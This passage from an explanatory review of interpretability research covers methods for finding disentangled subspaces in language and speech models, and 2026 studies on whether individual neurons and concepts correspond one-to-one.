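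Suppose three colours lie along three arrows in a horizontal plane, two shapes lie along a vertical axis, and every data point is the sum of one colour and one shape, each with its own strength. Seen only in the horizontal plane, the points fall on three lines, so every point has close neighbours. If we instead combine the vertical axis with one horizontal axis, the points spread over the whole plane and the nearest neighbour is usually farther away. Huang and Hahn's method, neighbor distance minimization, uses this difference:

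1. It rotates the space and divides the new coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
2. It adjusts the rotation to make the average distance to the nearest neighbour inside each block as small as possible.
3. It regularly estimates the mutual information between blocks, and merges two blocks if they share too much.
4. It stops when no pair of blocks is above the threshold.

In a toy network that packed two groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly. Huang and Hahn then tested it on GPT-2 Small, an early language model in which other researchers had traced how certain information moves. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with its contents from a different text, and measured whether the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces. An even spread scores 0, and complete concentration scores close to 1.

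Their subspaces averaged 0.71 over five tests. The best of the other methods averaged 0.56, although that method had higher unadjusted scores in two tests. Blocks made from the residual stream's own coordinates averaged 0.21, the same as blocks from a random rotation, so in this model the individual coordinates had no special link to the information in the tests. In a two-billion-parameter model, their method found separate subspaces for context and memory, the two sources that Islam and colleagues studied with labels.

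These subspaces are blocks in the sense of weak disentanglement, except that they lie at an angle to the coordinate axes, which the definition of Higgins and colleagues allows. But low mutual information between blocks does not guarantee that each block holds a whole concept. The code that stores four colours as two independent numbers would pass the test even if the two numbers were in different blocks.

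### Which subspace holds a concept?

Naowarat and colleagues propose four measures for checking a subspace. Two concern containment, meaning the subspace holds all the information about a concept and the rest of the representation holds none. The other two concern disentanglement from a second concept. The table uses a gender subspace, with profession as the second concept.

| Measure | What a linear classifier tries to read | Good result |
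|---|---|---|
| Retention | gender, from the gender subspace | as accurate as with the whole representation |
| Leakage | gender, from everything outside it | no better than always guessing the commoner gender |
| Purity | profession, from the gender subspace | no better than always guessing the commonest profession |
| Interference | profession, from everything outside it | as accurate as with the whole representation |

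Purity resembles modularity, and low leakage is related to compactness because it rules out a second copy of the concept outside the subspace. Neither purity nor low leakage limits the number of dimensions in the subspace.

They tested the measures on short biographies labeled with 28 professions and two genders, using the internal codes of BERT, an older language model. They estimated the subspaces with logistic regression, which finds the directions that best separate the labels, and with LEACE, a method for erasing a concept. Both methods found a one-dimensional gender subspace with the best possible retention. But a classifier could still predict gender from the information outside the logistic regression subspace, while almost no gender information remained outside the LEACE subspace.

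A code with two copies of gender, (g, g), shows how this can happen. The direction (1, 0) gives g, but the other coordinate still holds the second copy, so leakage is complete. The direction (1, 1) also gives g, and what remains is the difference between the copies, which is zero. Both subspaces are one-dimensional and retain g perfectly. So reading a concept from one direction does not show that the concept has only one. Naowarat and colleagues warn that conclusions about a concept's geometry may hold for one subspace and fail for another.

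Erasing gender did not make profession harder to read, but erasing the LEACE profession subspace made gender harder to read. A classifier could also partly read gender from the profession subspaces. Some of this overlap may reflect the data. If most nurses in the biographies are women, even a subspace that encodes only profession gives information about gender. High purity for gender is also easy to achieve, because one number can hardly distinguish 28 professions.

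A concept with an open-ended list of values was harder to capture in a subspace. In HuBERT, a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues estimated a subspace for speaker identity from 40 people and tested it on 40 others. Every method lost speaker information and left some outside the subspace. Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers helped only slightly. Increasing its size from 40 towards 700 dimensions helped steadily, but the larger subspaces also held more information about speech sounds.

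### Does each neuron have one job?

Interpretability researchers turned to directions and dictionaries partly because neurons looked polysemantic: one neuron responded to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still presents superposition as a cause of this. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons more useful than this account suggests, showing that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the entries of sparse autoencoders.

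In October 2026 Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that the evidence for arbitrary mixing had been misread. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. Its main figures come from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which examined neuron poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood.

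Cammarata explains much of the apparent mixing as neurons expanding from one concept to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how far a researcher looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

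These figures support a weaker claim than modularity, because a neuron that responds to the Titanic and faintly to steam engines carries information about both. Counting poles also makes the result look stricter than it is, because a neuron that responds to one concept when positive and an unrelated concept when negative counts as two clean poles.

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) intervened on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few specialised groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues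 also state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of the Gospel of John. Its inputs mix software with scripture, but it adds only "John" to the output. The 1% figure therefore supports modularity in what neurons write, but not in what activates them.

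### Does each concept have one neuron?

Even if each neuron represents only one concept, a concept can be spread across several neurons. In Code C, for example, each dimension encodes one factor, but colour takes up two dimensions. The neuron findings mainly concern modularity, whereas the strict rule also requires compactness.

Cammarata's image models show the difference between weak and strict disentanglement. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and in larger versions that neuron split into many neurons for specific cars. Each neuron still represented one concept, but "car" was now spread over many neurons. Each specific type of car could also be counted as its own concept, so the answer again depends on which concepts the researcher lists.

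Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. A fact stored this way has no single neuron of its own and would score low on the neuron knockout test of Mahon and colleagues. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people can still interpret how the model stores it.

Smaller behaviours can also depend on groups of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a group of six neurons behind the choice of the word "an". Removing them changed the model's predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. When these six and four always-active neurons were kept and all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers were removed, the median divergence was only 0.053. The paper also cites Feucht and colleagues, who found 28 neurons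 for base-10 addition in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Both groups are small for a large model, but they exceed the single neuron that the strict rule allows. The 2026 paper's method left many other prompts unexplained, possibly because their computations involve too many neurons for it to find.

If a model represented a concept with a single neuron, that neuron should detect the concept very well. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons from models with public weights to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Harmful text covers many concepts, so this is only weak evidence that information about any one of them lies outside the neuron that best detects it. Steering the models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained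 methods.

Larger models also use more neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token to keep the rise in error within 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This does not settle whether each concept needs more neurons, because a larger model may also use more concepts per token.

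Some of the disagreement between the neuron view and the direction view may come from looking at different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream and 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 neurons in all. Even if every neuron represented exactly one concept, their output vectors could not all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors argues that packing features everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression more. If this is right, a concept can have a neuron dedicated to it and still share every coordinate of the residual stream with other concepts.
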